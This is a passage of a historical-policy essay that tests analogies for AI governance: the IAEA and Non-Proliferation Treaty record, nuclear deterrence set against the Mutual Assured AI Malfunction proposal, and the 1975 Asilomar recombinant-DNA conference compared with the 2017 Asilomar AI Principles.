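Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and said this would happen "unless we are successful", so his figure was a warning about what might follow if diplomacy failed. It may also have been too high. American estimates leaned heavily on which countries would be able to build a bomb, and many of those countries turned out not to want one. Subtracting nine from 25 therefore does not show how many countries the treaty stopped from getting the bomb.

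Several countries usually cited as examples of nuclear restraint had reasons besides the Non-Proliferation Treaty to hold back. Sweden studied building a bomb for years but had largely lost interest before the treaty existed, partly because a nuclear force would have taken money from the rest of its defences. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and neither ratified the treaty until the mid-1970s.

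South Korea and Taiwan are the best evidence that signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty was not enough to stop a country from seeking nuclear weapons. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while it had a secret weapons programme. It gave up its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium the next year, after American officials made clear that the alliance was at stake. Taiwan had ratified in 1970, and the United States had to make it stop weapons work twice, in the 1970s and in 1988. Libya was also a member when it bought enrichment equipment on the black market. It made little progress and abandoned the effort in 2003, after years of sanctions and secret talks with Britain and the United States.

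The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions worked mainly as a threat. Once American law in the 1970s made it likely that a country seeking the bomb would lose aid, countries that depended on the United States mostly did not try. Those that went ahead, such as Pakistan, had already decided that they could withstand the sanctions. This would explain why sanctions look useless to anyone who studies only the cases where governments imposed them.

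The treaty still seems to have mattered, though its effect is hard to measure. Countries with no interest in the bomb are the most willing to promise not to build one, so members would pursue nuclear weapons less often than non-members even if the treaty did nothing. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that members were less likely to do so. The treaty probably also made American pressure more effective, because officials could point to a broken promise.

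North Korea's case shows that inspectors can detect a violation without being able to stop it. In 1992, soon after their first visits, inspectors found signs that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments could not agree on a response that would stop the weapons program.

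The popular version therefore gives the inspectorate too much credit, because American alliances, threats and money also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. An IAEA for AI, set up on its own, would copy only the part of the system that finds violations. It would still need powerful governments willing to act on its findings, and the most powerful governments in AI also host the leading companies.

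### What the critics attack

Like most critics of nuclear analogies, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI is unlike nuclear technology. They describe three differences in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. It has no scarce ingredient like plutonium or enriched uranium that a few countries could withhold. Its value rises gradually with performance, whereas even one crude atomic bomb changes a country's position in the world.

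Their second reason matters most. They describe the non-proliferation system as "essentially an export cartel", which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, but they expect control over chips to weaken, citing the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, the likelihood that Chinese firms will catch up, and better algorithms that need fewer chips. Klyman and Piliero are more hopeful about chips, which they regard as the one fortunate similarity between nuclear technology and AI, because the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. But they agree that once a company has released a model openly, nobody can do much to stop it spreading.

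The word "cartel" fairly describes part of the record, because the main suppliers began to coordinate their export rules after India's nuclear test in 1974. But technology also leaked. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took enrichment designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Horowitz and Kahn also attribute the system to a "unique global consensus on nuclear dangers", but France and China stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined.

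So nuclear technology was harder to contain than they suggest, and its contrast with AI is smaller, though still large. Khan's customers, like the Soviet Union after its wartime spying, had to build their own plants, which someone who steals a finished AI model does not have to do.

Klyman and Piliero also draw a faulty comparison, which rests on a factual mistake about nuclear technology. They argue that it has "hard lines between peaceful and military use", which AI lacks, and that extracting plutonium from spent fuel has no peaceful purpose. But France has extracted plutonium commercially for decades to make reactor fuel. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, which is why Iran's plants have caused so much alarm.

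The lines that do exist came partly from negotiation. Klyman and Piliero themselves mention that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, under which partners receive fuel and agree not to enrich their own. Governments might be able to draw some similar lines for AI, but it would be harder because the same model that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and inspectors would have no separate plant to look for.

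Both pairs of critics prefer other models. Horowitz and Kahn favour bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero suggest agreements that limit behaviour rather than the technology, such as the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking. These may be better models for AI, but someone would have to check their histories too.

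### Twelve years, then forty more

The IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima. Its members approved comprehensive safeguards 26 years after the bombing and the Additional Protocol 52 years after it. The same intervals counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put an AI agency in 2034, full inspections of declared work in 2048 and the means to look for hidden work in 2074. AI diplomacy need not move at that pace, but Hassabis thinks that AGI is "probably only a few short years away". Anyone who shares his view cannot use the IAEA as evidence that an inspectorate would be ready in time.

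Diplomats have been quicker to arrange talks. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* describes a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies and researchers. They will meet again in New York in May 2027. But a forum like this has no inspectors, and the corrected history suggests that getting from talks to inspections takes longer than starting talks.

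The same history helps the case for starting with a modest agency. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) proposes an International AI Agency that would begin as a coalition of willing countries, scientists and companies. It would gather evidence, agree on standards for safety tests and incident reports, and build legitimacy over time. It would not license models or wait for a universal treaty. This is fairly normal compared with the IAEA of 1961, which had rules for small reactors, though the agency looks too weak for the comparison to anyone who believes the popular version of the IAEA's history.

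It also weakens two common objections. SiliconANGLE cites analysts who want the G7 to accept the companies' offer of help with standards only if the resulting agreement is enforceable. A similar condition in 1957 would probably have prevented the IAEA's creation, leaving the treaty with no trained inspectors to rely on in 1970. In Lenta.ru, Vadim Kozyulin objects that the spread of AI is too hard to control. The IAEA's founders set up the agency before they could control the spread of nuclear technology, and they meant to encourage that spread.

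But the fact that one weak agency grew stronger does not show that weak agencies usually do. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, still has no inspection body. An advocate who cites the IAEA but omits the convention makes a selection error.

The improvements at the IAEA also followed failures. Suppliers tightened their exports because India had exploded a nuclear device, and governments agreed to the Additional Protocol because Iraq had deceived the inspectors. Iraq had no finished bomb in 1991 and had just lost a war, so the agency's members could take six years to agree on a remedy. People who fear losing control of an AI system doubt that they would have that long after the first serious failure.

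## Nuclear deterrence as a model for rivalry over AI

People who doubt that an inspectorate for AI would be set up in time sometimes turn instead to nuclear deterrence, the threats that supposedly kept the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

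### Mutual assured destruction

The theory of mutual assured destruction (MAD) starts from second-strike capability, a country's ability to do unacceptable damage to an attacker after being hit first. A country gets this ability by putting some of its nuclear weapons where a surprise attack can't reach them, for example in submarines. Once both rivals have it, neither can win a nuclear war by striking first, so neither has a good reason to start one.

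According to Gavin's *Beyond Deterrence*, the theory of nuclear deterrence implies that both countries are safest when their missiles can survive an attack but their cities are exposed. Weapons beyond those needed for a second strike waste money. Weapons that could destroy the enemy's missiles in their silos, and defences that could shoot them down, are also dangerous, because the enemy may fire before it loses its deterrent.

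Green's *The Revolution that Failed* dates the finished theory to the 1980s, when most of the Cold War was over. In the popular version, leaders believed it all along, and peace held because both superpowers accepted that they were vulnerable. The American Prospect (1994) called a similar account "orthodox history", and a teaching text from the Virginia Military Institute describes a "mutually-recognized balance of terror". Hendrycks and colleagues use much the same version. They write that nations accepted their vulnerability, cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and credit mutual assured destruction with restraining the arms race.

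### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The case for MAIM starts from rivals' fear of a state that builds superintelligence. That state might be able to dominate every other state if it kept control of the system, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless, and it would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals would therefore threaten to disable the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would have less reason to begin.

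Hendrycks and colleagues think governments would drift into this situation anyway, and they want to make it less dangerous. Under their proposal, governments would tell each other which activities they would not tolerate, respond mildly at first, escalate in steps, and eventually allow inspections. The main example of an intolerable activity is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. MAIM is meant to last only some years, until states can agree on an arrangement they can verify better.

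Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), states threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), they threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Oscar Delaney object that MAIM lacks features that made MAD work, such as reliable retaliation and certainty about who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM needs neither, because a sabotaged project stops whether or not anyone knows who did it. They call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Six months earlier, Hendrycks's institute, the Center for AI Safety, had written in *AI Safety Newsletter #49* that the MAIM dynamic "mirrors" MAD.

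### What the superpowers did

In American policy, "assured destruction" was largely a way to decide how many weapons to buy. The war plan of autumn 1962 aimed only 18 per cent of its weapons at cities and industry, and most of the rest at Soviet forces. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce*, Robert McNamara turned against targeting Soviet forces partly because the armed services, especially the Air Force, could use it to justify bigger budgets. Arms Control Wonk (2011) explains that this approach had no natural limit, since the Soviet Union could respond by building more missiles, each a new target.

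*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, a 1966 paper on the coming budget, defined assured destruction as a "clear and unmistakable ability" to destroy Soviet or Chinese society even after a surprise attack. McNamara calculated that the planned forces could do this and turned down some of the Joint Chiefs' requests, including $333 million of equipment to help Polaris missiles get past Soviet defences. *The Great Society and the Politics of Assured Destruction, 1963–1966* links the doctrine to President Johnson's need to hold down military spending while he paid for domestic programmes. The doctrine also depended on a guess that the Soviet Union would not try to match the American arsenal, which turned out to be wrong.

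McNamara accepted that the United States was vulnerable. He estimated that 28 per cent of Americans would die in a war in 1971 even if the United States struck first. He still listed limiting the damage as an aim, and he noted that each side seemed to see the other's forces as a possible first-strike threat.

Later officials tried harder to escape mutual assured destruction (MAD). Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, recounts that James Schlesinger, Nixon's defence secretary, was stunned to find that the war plans still called for the rigid, massive attack that everyone thought Kennedy had discarded. Schlesinger asked for more flexible plans and for missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos, and the Carter and Reagan administrations continued the work. In *Roundtable Review* (Hymans, Long and colleagues, 2013), Austin Long concludes that no Cold War president accepted MAD as an inescapable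 fact. The United States had promised to use nuclear weapons if necessary to defend Western Europe, and the promise was hard to believe if keeping it meant national suicide.

In *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), Brendan Green and Austin Long found that Soviet leaders late in the Cold War were unsure they could keep a secure second strike, as American forces were getting better at hitting missile silos and tracking submarines. Many Americans had the opposite fear, that Soviet missiles could soon destroy American ones. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Podvig used Soviet documents to show that American analysts had overestimated how accurate those missiles were.

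Scholars disagree about why the nuclear competition continued. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11* summarises Green's argument that the nuclear stalemate was fragile enough to make seeking an advantage rational. Scott Sagan, in *Book Review Roundtable*, would give more weight to organisations and bureaucracies. If Green is right, governments will compete over AI even when they understand the danger, whereas on Sagan's view some of the pressure to compete comes from agencies and contractors that a determined government could restrain.

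Arms control did not end the search for advantage either. The ABM Treaty did limit defences until the United States withdrew in 2002. But Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, regretted the loss of American superiority and agreed to the treaty when they could not afford to regain it. In *Negotiating Primacy*, Cameron (2025) argues that the 1991 START treaty, which cut long-range weapons, looked like a compromise but reflected the victory of Washington's idea of stability over Moscow's.

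Some of the peace was luck, as with the stray U-2 during the Cuban missile crisis. In November 1979, screens at an American warning centre showed a huge Soviet attack because data from an exercise had got into the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported sunlight on clouds as five American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. Other checks stood between these alarms and a launch, so nobody can say how close they came to starting a war. This list is probably incomplete. Maloney (2016) thinks that accidents in the Soviet nuclear forces in the two years after Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise, may have been more dangerous than the exercise itself, and notes that nobody has studied them as thoroughly as American accidents.

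### Gavin and the war that did not happen

Gavin's *Nuclear Statecraft* (2012) argues that much thinking about nuclear policy rests on poor history. Strategists deduced how leaders should behave, and later writers mistook the theory for a record of what leaders did.

One of Gavin's main examples is "flexible response", the doctrine under which Kennedy supposedly replaced plans for an all-out nuclear attack with stronger conventional forces in Europe. Gavin came to the subject accidentally while studying America's balance of payments, and found officials trying to bring troops home to save money. In his account, the doctrine was partly a way to reassure West Germany so it wouldn't want its own bomb. NATO's supreme commander, General Lyman Lemnitzer, forbade his staff to use the term because so many of them didn't know what it meant.

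The reviewers in the H-Diplo roundtable on Gavin's book mostly agree with him. Philip Zelikow sums up Gavin's advice about any argument that relies on nuclear history as "don't trust it". But Zelikow thinks Gavin pays too much attention to presidents. Missiles with several accurate warheads, which Zelikow considers the most destabilising development of the period, came mainly from a small group of engineers and officers.

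Joshua Rovner objects to Gavin's chapter on Berlin, where the superpowers confronted each other between 1958 and 1962. Gavin shows that both sides were bluffing and argues that this made a fatal misunderstanding more likely. Rovner thinks the quotations Gavin uses could also show that neither leader would have fought over the city. When Khrushchev was asked what he would do if his threats failed, he answered, "we'll try something else." Gavin considers the evidence contradictory, but Rovner complains that Gavin never weighs it. Rovner also doubts that historians would have given better advice than the strategists. Kennedy took a useful lesson in caution from Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, which Rovner calls deeply flawed as history.

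Everyone in this debate also faces the difficulty Gavin raised about the third world war, that it is hard to show why something did not happen. Nuclear weapons may have stopped Soviet leaders from attacking, or those leaders may never have wanted to attack. Robert Jervis writes that informed American officials worried little about a direct attack on the United States and much more about Europe.

Forty years without a nuclear war is also weaker evidence for the safety of deterrence than it seems. If the risk had been 2 per cent a year, the world would still have had about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one. Anyone who wants to copy deterrence for AI needs to know whether it was safe or the world was lucky.

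### What MAIM needs from the Cold War

The claim that rivals would not tolerate a bid for superintelligence depends on how much the winner seems likely to gain and on how governments have responded to earlier threats of this kind, not on MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that prevention is the closer precedent, but its record is mixed. The Soviet Union faced an American nuclear monopoly from 1945 and responded by racing to build its own bomb. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, some American officials favoured a preventive attack, but the committee that Johnson appointed recommended everything short of one. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that this pushed Iraq towards a secret weapons programme. In Iran, which Hendrycks and Khoja use as an example, the IAEA has had to withdraw its inspectors after attacks there.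 Attacks can therefore reduce the transparency that MAIM is supposed to produce.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, argues that sabotage would only delay a project, and that a government expecting world domination might accept a delay. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, add that a country that stops voluntarily is about as badly off as one that is sabotaged, since it loses the programme either way. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats are useful even against a determined rival, because they force it to spend money on protection and steer it away from the riskiest methods. This is a reasonable case for slowing a race, which is a more modest goal than deterring one.

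MAIM depends most on the popular version of MAD where it needs governments to leave their AI projects exposed to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. MAD allowed the superpowers to protect their weapons, yet they still spent decades trying to make their cities less vulnerable and each other's weapons more vulnerable. The ABM Treaty shows that governments can agree to limit their defences, but one treaty signed partly for lack of money is weak evidence that they would expose the project they are competing over. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

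Deterrence also requires each side to know what the other is doing. A missile launch is a distinct event, while AI research speeds up gradually. American analysts badly misjudged the missile gap even though missiles are large objects that satellites can photograph. MIRI considers the argument circular because threats are supposed to win inspections, but a government needs something like inspections to know when to carry out its threats. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months or years, that vague warnings can deter too, and that poor visibility would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM. The last point is fair, but false alarms do more harm when governments have committed themselves to acting on their suspicions.

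Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAD succeeded even though its assumptions were under strain, so critics should not expect MAIM to meet every textbook condition. This argument relies on the popular version of the history, in which MAD caused the peace. If the peace was partly luck, the strained assumptions are a reason for more caution. The corrected history leaves their warning about conflict over superintelligence largely intact, but gives little support to the hope that mutual threats would produce stability.

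### Détente

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) calls for a rapid move to détente, the Cold War term for the easing of tension between the superpowers in the 1970s, based on an arms control agreement covering AI. He also wants the United States and China to stop the most dangerous models from spreading, much as the superpowers cooperated on nuclear non-proliferation.

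Ferguson compares America's lead in AI to its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. He fears that China, expecting an American cyberattack, might act first by taking control of the Taiwan Strait and with it the factories that make nearly all the most advanced chips. If he is right, a threatened rival might not choose the limited sabotage envisaged under MAIM.

Ferguson admits that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, and that the agreements of the 1970s were fragile. He argues that China needs to negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. But the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, when it rejected the Baruch Plan and continued developing its own bomb. Ferguson answers that the United States must restrain itself first, and he doubts that its present leaders will.

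Gavin questions the order of events Ferguson relies on. He argues that détente came before arms control and had deeper causes, since tension fell when the superpowers settled political disputes and rose when they reopened them. The Berlin crises ended ten years before the ABM Treaty, once both sides could accept a divided Germany that had no nuclear weapons. If he is right, the United States and China would probably need an understanding about Taiwan before limits on AI could last. Ferguson treats Taiwan as the most likely place for a crisis but proposes no settlement.

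## The 1975 Asilomar conference and self-regulation by scientists

Ferguson's détente would be a bargain between governments, but others would start with the scientists and companies that build AI. In a letter to Newsday's *Musings* (2026), a reader asked them to hold a meeting like the one in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Biologists met there to discuss recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They can put it into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides. Drug companies now make insulin this way. In 1975 nobody knew whether a bacterium carrying a gene from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and give people cancer.

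In the popular version of Asilomar, the scientists noticed the danger, stopped work, met, wrote their own rules and kept the public safe without government. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility*, which criticizes this story, calls the conference "near-mythic". The first half of the story is largely accurate, but the second half leaves out the federal agency that made the scientists' recommendations a condition of funding and the city council that wrote stricter rules into law. It also assumes that the public was in danger.

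### The experiment that Mertz put off

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, was preparing to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan that June on a course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, was alarmed enough to telephone Berg. Berg consulted other scientists, and by the autumn he had postponed putting the genes into *E. coli*.

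*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) is the fullest short account of what followed. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981 and set up its rules on recombinant DNA, so he had a stake in how the events were portrayed. But he worked from tape recordings of the conference as well as people's memories.

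He also records an early case in which self-restraint did not work well. Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses he thought might be dangerous with anyone who would not agree to take precautions. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, told Lewis of several ways he could be forced to hand them over. The NIH eventually backed Lewis and had recipients sign an agreement, but several of them broke it.

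The first Asilomar meeting, in January 1973, covered tumour viruses. About 100 scientists attended, nearly all of them American, and the organisers did not invite the press. Recombinant DNA does not appear in the published proceedings. That June, at a conference in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described an enzyme that made splicing DNA far easier. "Now we can combine any DNA," someone called out. The attendees voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

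In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other was splicing in DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. They asked for care with DNA from animals and did not ask for limits on the rest of the field, so the moratorium was partial.

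Seven months before they met at Asilomar, they also asked the director of the NIH, a government agency, to set up a committee that would assess the hazards and write guidelines. In France, the state research agency imposed the same pause through its grant reviews. Nobody enforced the pause in the United States, but Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that scientists universally observed it, including those who thought it unnecessary.

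### Four days in February

About 150 people came to the second meeting, including 16 reporters and a few lawyers. According to a news item reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, the scientists agreed at Asilomar to stop laboratory work. This misstates the record in a way that flatters them, because they had stopped the previous summer and were meeting to decide how to start again.

The main idea at Asilomar was to match the precautions to the danger. For riskier experiments, researchers would need more secure laboratories (physical containment) and weakened bacteria or viruses that could not survive outside them (biological containment). The British biologist Sydney Brenner argued hard for biological containment. But nobody could say how dangerous any experiment was, and the scientists had put off the experiments they needed to find out.

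The scientists did not agree easily. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without detailed restrictions. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, feared that any recommendations would harden into legislation. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience handling germs that could cause an epidemic. They admitted that they probably had too little.

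On the third evening, the lawyer Alexander Capron told the scientists that the public would insist on having a say through government. Fifty years later, in an interview reported by Michigan Public (2025), he recalled that the lawyers had warned of less sympathetic outsiders "who would step in" if the scientists were careless. Another lawyer, Roger Dworkin, described what a court might do to a scientist or a university if someone fell ill, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the scientists' laboratories. According to Grace, many people thought the lawyers' session frightened the participants into agreeing on something the next day.

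The organisers stayed up that night writing a statement. In the morning a large majority backed Brenner's summary: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Berg called the final vote as the lunch bell rang. Four or five people voted against, among them Watson, Lederberg and Stanley Cohen, who said he could not support a text he had not seen.

Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* adds that Congress was preparing to impose strict regulations if the scientists did not agree by the end of the conference. Fredrickson's day-by-day account contains no such deadline, and the bills he describes came later. The participants certainly feared legislation, but they were trying to preempt it.

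The day after the conference, the NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. The full guidelines followed in June 1976 and set four levels of physical containment. P1, the lowest, allowed work at an ordinary bench with standard precautions, while P4 required a sealed laboratory of the kind used for the deadliest germs. The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. By then, a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, had concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. Grace writes that by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on anyone.

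The scientists drafted the rules, but the rules had force because the NIH paid for most of the research. The arrangement came partly from the scientists' sense of responsibility, and partly from their fear of lawsuits and Congress and their dependence on a single funder. The popular version credits only their sense of responsibility.

### Questions the organisers left out

The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of human beings off the agenda, although one working group recommended a treaty against military uses. Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, told Grace that the meeting succeeded largely because the organisers limited it to scientific questions. Many of the original leaders returned to Asilomar in 2000 at Capron's invitation. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) reports the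 2000 meeting's consensus that the 1975 conference had succeeded "only because" the organisers had narrowed the discussion to safety.

Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist who wrote a history of the controversy, considered this narrowness a fault. He thought the participants looked mainly at experiments they wanted to do themselves and ignored what companies or anyone else outside universities might do with the technique. Both sides may be right, but if leaving out the hard questions made agreement possible, the agreement is poor evidence that scientists could have settled those questions.

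Commercial interests were already involved before the conference. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, notes that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium, and that Berg knew about the plans. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976.

Neither Mertz nor Pollack is on the list of participants that Fredrickson printed. Yi thinks Mertz's absence mattered because she had studied the social dangers of genetic engineering as an undergraduate and was used to weighing them against the medical benefits. Ecologists and organisations concerned with public health or worker safety were also missing.

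Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter arguing that biologists could not regulate the technique wisely by themselves and that the public had to take part in the decisions. Copies circulated on the third morning, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. One signer, the Harvard geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, apparently had an invitation and did not come, so the organisers had not shut out every critic.

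### The city council

Science for the People found a more receptive audience in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Aidinoff and Kaiser use the city as their example of public oversight, and Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, traces the effects of the city's rules over the next forty years.

In February 1976 Harvard, which was planning a P3 laboratory, placed a small classified notice in a local newspaper about renovating laboratory space. The notice did not mention recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists objected, and in June the *Boston Phoenix* put the dispute on its cover. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been fighting Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking, called public hearings. In a press release quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, he warned of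 a creation that "slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator".

Scheffler thinks Vellucci's lasting contribution was to make recombinant DNA a matter of public health, over which American cities have long had broad powers. Vellucci did this by asking about drains and neighbours, whereas the biologists at Asilomar had discussed what happened inside laboratories.

The city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and Krimsky. The board declined to rule on the philosophical questions and reported in January 1977 that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra restrictions and health checks for the people who did it. The council then made the guidelines binding, banned P4 work and set up a committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees. Baltimore complained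 to MIT that the city forbade work the NIH allowed, writing, "We need to be cloning now." Harvard biologists had to borrow space elsewhere until their laboratory was ready.

The city's rules mattered more once companies arrived, because the NIH could not bind a company that took none of its money and Congress never passed a law to do so. In 1980 Biogen, founded by scientists from Harvard, MIT and Europe, wanted a laboratory in Cambridge. Its enquiry revealed that the city had accidentally repealed its own rules two years earlier. Biogen helped the city restore and extend them, and accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. But it resisted a full public review of its permit every year, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on the site.

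The Genetics Institute, another new company, tried to set up in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to a meeting in early 1981, the aldermen would not issue a permit, and the company gave up. It met more opposition in Boston and moved to Cambridge in 1982. That June a Biogen technician mistakenly poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. Biogen said the bacteria were harmless, but its president took water samples from the sewers and answered questions from city officials.

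Banks also had reason to like the rules. Scheffler explains in MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) that a lender financing a building worries about permits and sewer access ten years ahead. Lenders began asking the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had been through the approval process. The industry's association later urged other towns to copy Cambridge's ordinance, and by 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had rules on recombinant DNA.

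Scheffler's evidence is strong against the claim that strict local rules drive an industry away, but weaker as evidence that the rules attracted it. Biogen's scientific advisers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, which in practice meant Cambridge. In California, Genentech chose South San Francisco partly to avoid the regulations it expected elsewhere, and a large industry grew up there too. The Genetics Institute's experience best supports Scheffler's view, because the company found a city without rules harder to deal with than a city with strict ones.

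### Whether it worked

Berg defended the conference to Grace partly on the grounds that scientists had won public confidence by raising the alarm about their own research. He also said that having reporters in the room kept the meeting from looking like a secret deal. Grace adds that the attention to safety improved laboratory habits generally, which had become slack as chemists and others untrained in handling germs rushed into the field. The guidelines were also loosened as evidence came in, which is often harder to do with a statute.

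MIRI commissioned Grace's study to check whether the "basic story" about Asilomar was true before anyone applied it to AI. Few others in this debate have checked. She concluded that the feared dangers were almost non-existent. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists of 1975 should have known that.

This weakens the claim that self-regulation kept the public safe. Fredrickson is right that it would be unfair to judge the participants' conduct by a safety record they could not foresee. But the case doesn't show how well self-regulation would handle a real danger, because none arose. The weakened *E. coli* also turned out to be hardier than its designers believed.

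Grace illustrates what the precautions could have achieved by supposing that a dangerous organism would escape about once a month and that better procedures halve the rate. The procedures would halve the harm from an organism that causes a stomach ache, but if the organism would destroy civilisation, they would only delay that by about a month.

She also doubts that the participants would have shut down a large part of their field if the evidence had looked worse. Some thought nobody should ever restrict science. Several observed that colleagues tended to find their own experiments safe and other people's risky, and Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if the work had been his. Roy Curtiss, a participant, told Greenfieldboyce (2025) that the scientists were "essentially evaluating their own work".

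Historians and sociologists of science have taken this objection further. Benjamin Hurlbut argues that the Asilomar model gets democracy wrong because it lets the people who stand to gain from a technology decide which of its risks count and when the public may react. *Taking responsibility* blames this style of self-government for later distrust of scientists. This claim is hard to test because Americans had other reasons to distrust experts in the 1970s. In Cambridge, where residents had a say, nobody turned up to oppose Biogen's expansion in 1982, but the prospect of jobs and tax revenue may explain that as well as residents' involvement does.

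Compliance was less complete than admirers suggest. Grace reports that companies apparently always followed the NIH guidelines, though they were not required to. But Yi mentions a breach at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone the insulin gene. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, a founder of Biogen, took some of his cloning work to a British biological warfare laboratory because he feared that the Cambridge rules would delay it. This broke no rule, but it showed how easily a determined researcher could work elsewhere.

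### Asilomar for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, held an invitation-only conference on AI at the same site. The conference produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which cover research, ethics and long-term issues. They are voluntary and quite general, and thousands of people have signed them. For example, one principle is that advanced AI could profoundly change life on Earth and that people should plan for it with "commensurate care and resources".

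Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the institute used the Asilomar model to promote its own concern with the far future, limit the public's part in the debate and strengthen the industry's control over AI policy. The invitation list supports their point about the public. Their claim that much of the conference dealt with ways to avoid regulation has less support. One session description they quote is about how to update laws and international treaties to "keep pace with AI", which sounds more like an invitation to regulate.

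Treating the 1975 and 2017 Asilomar conferences as examples of one model misses what may be their most important difference. The biologists in 1975 produced a list of experiments and the containment each one needed, and the main funder of their field adopted it the next day. No funder enforced the 2017 AI principles, so a signatory who ignored them risked only embarrassment. In 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2017 conference, wanted a pause in training more powerful AI systems, it had to ask for one in an open letter.

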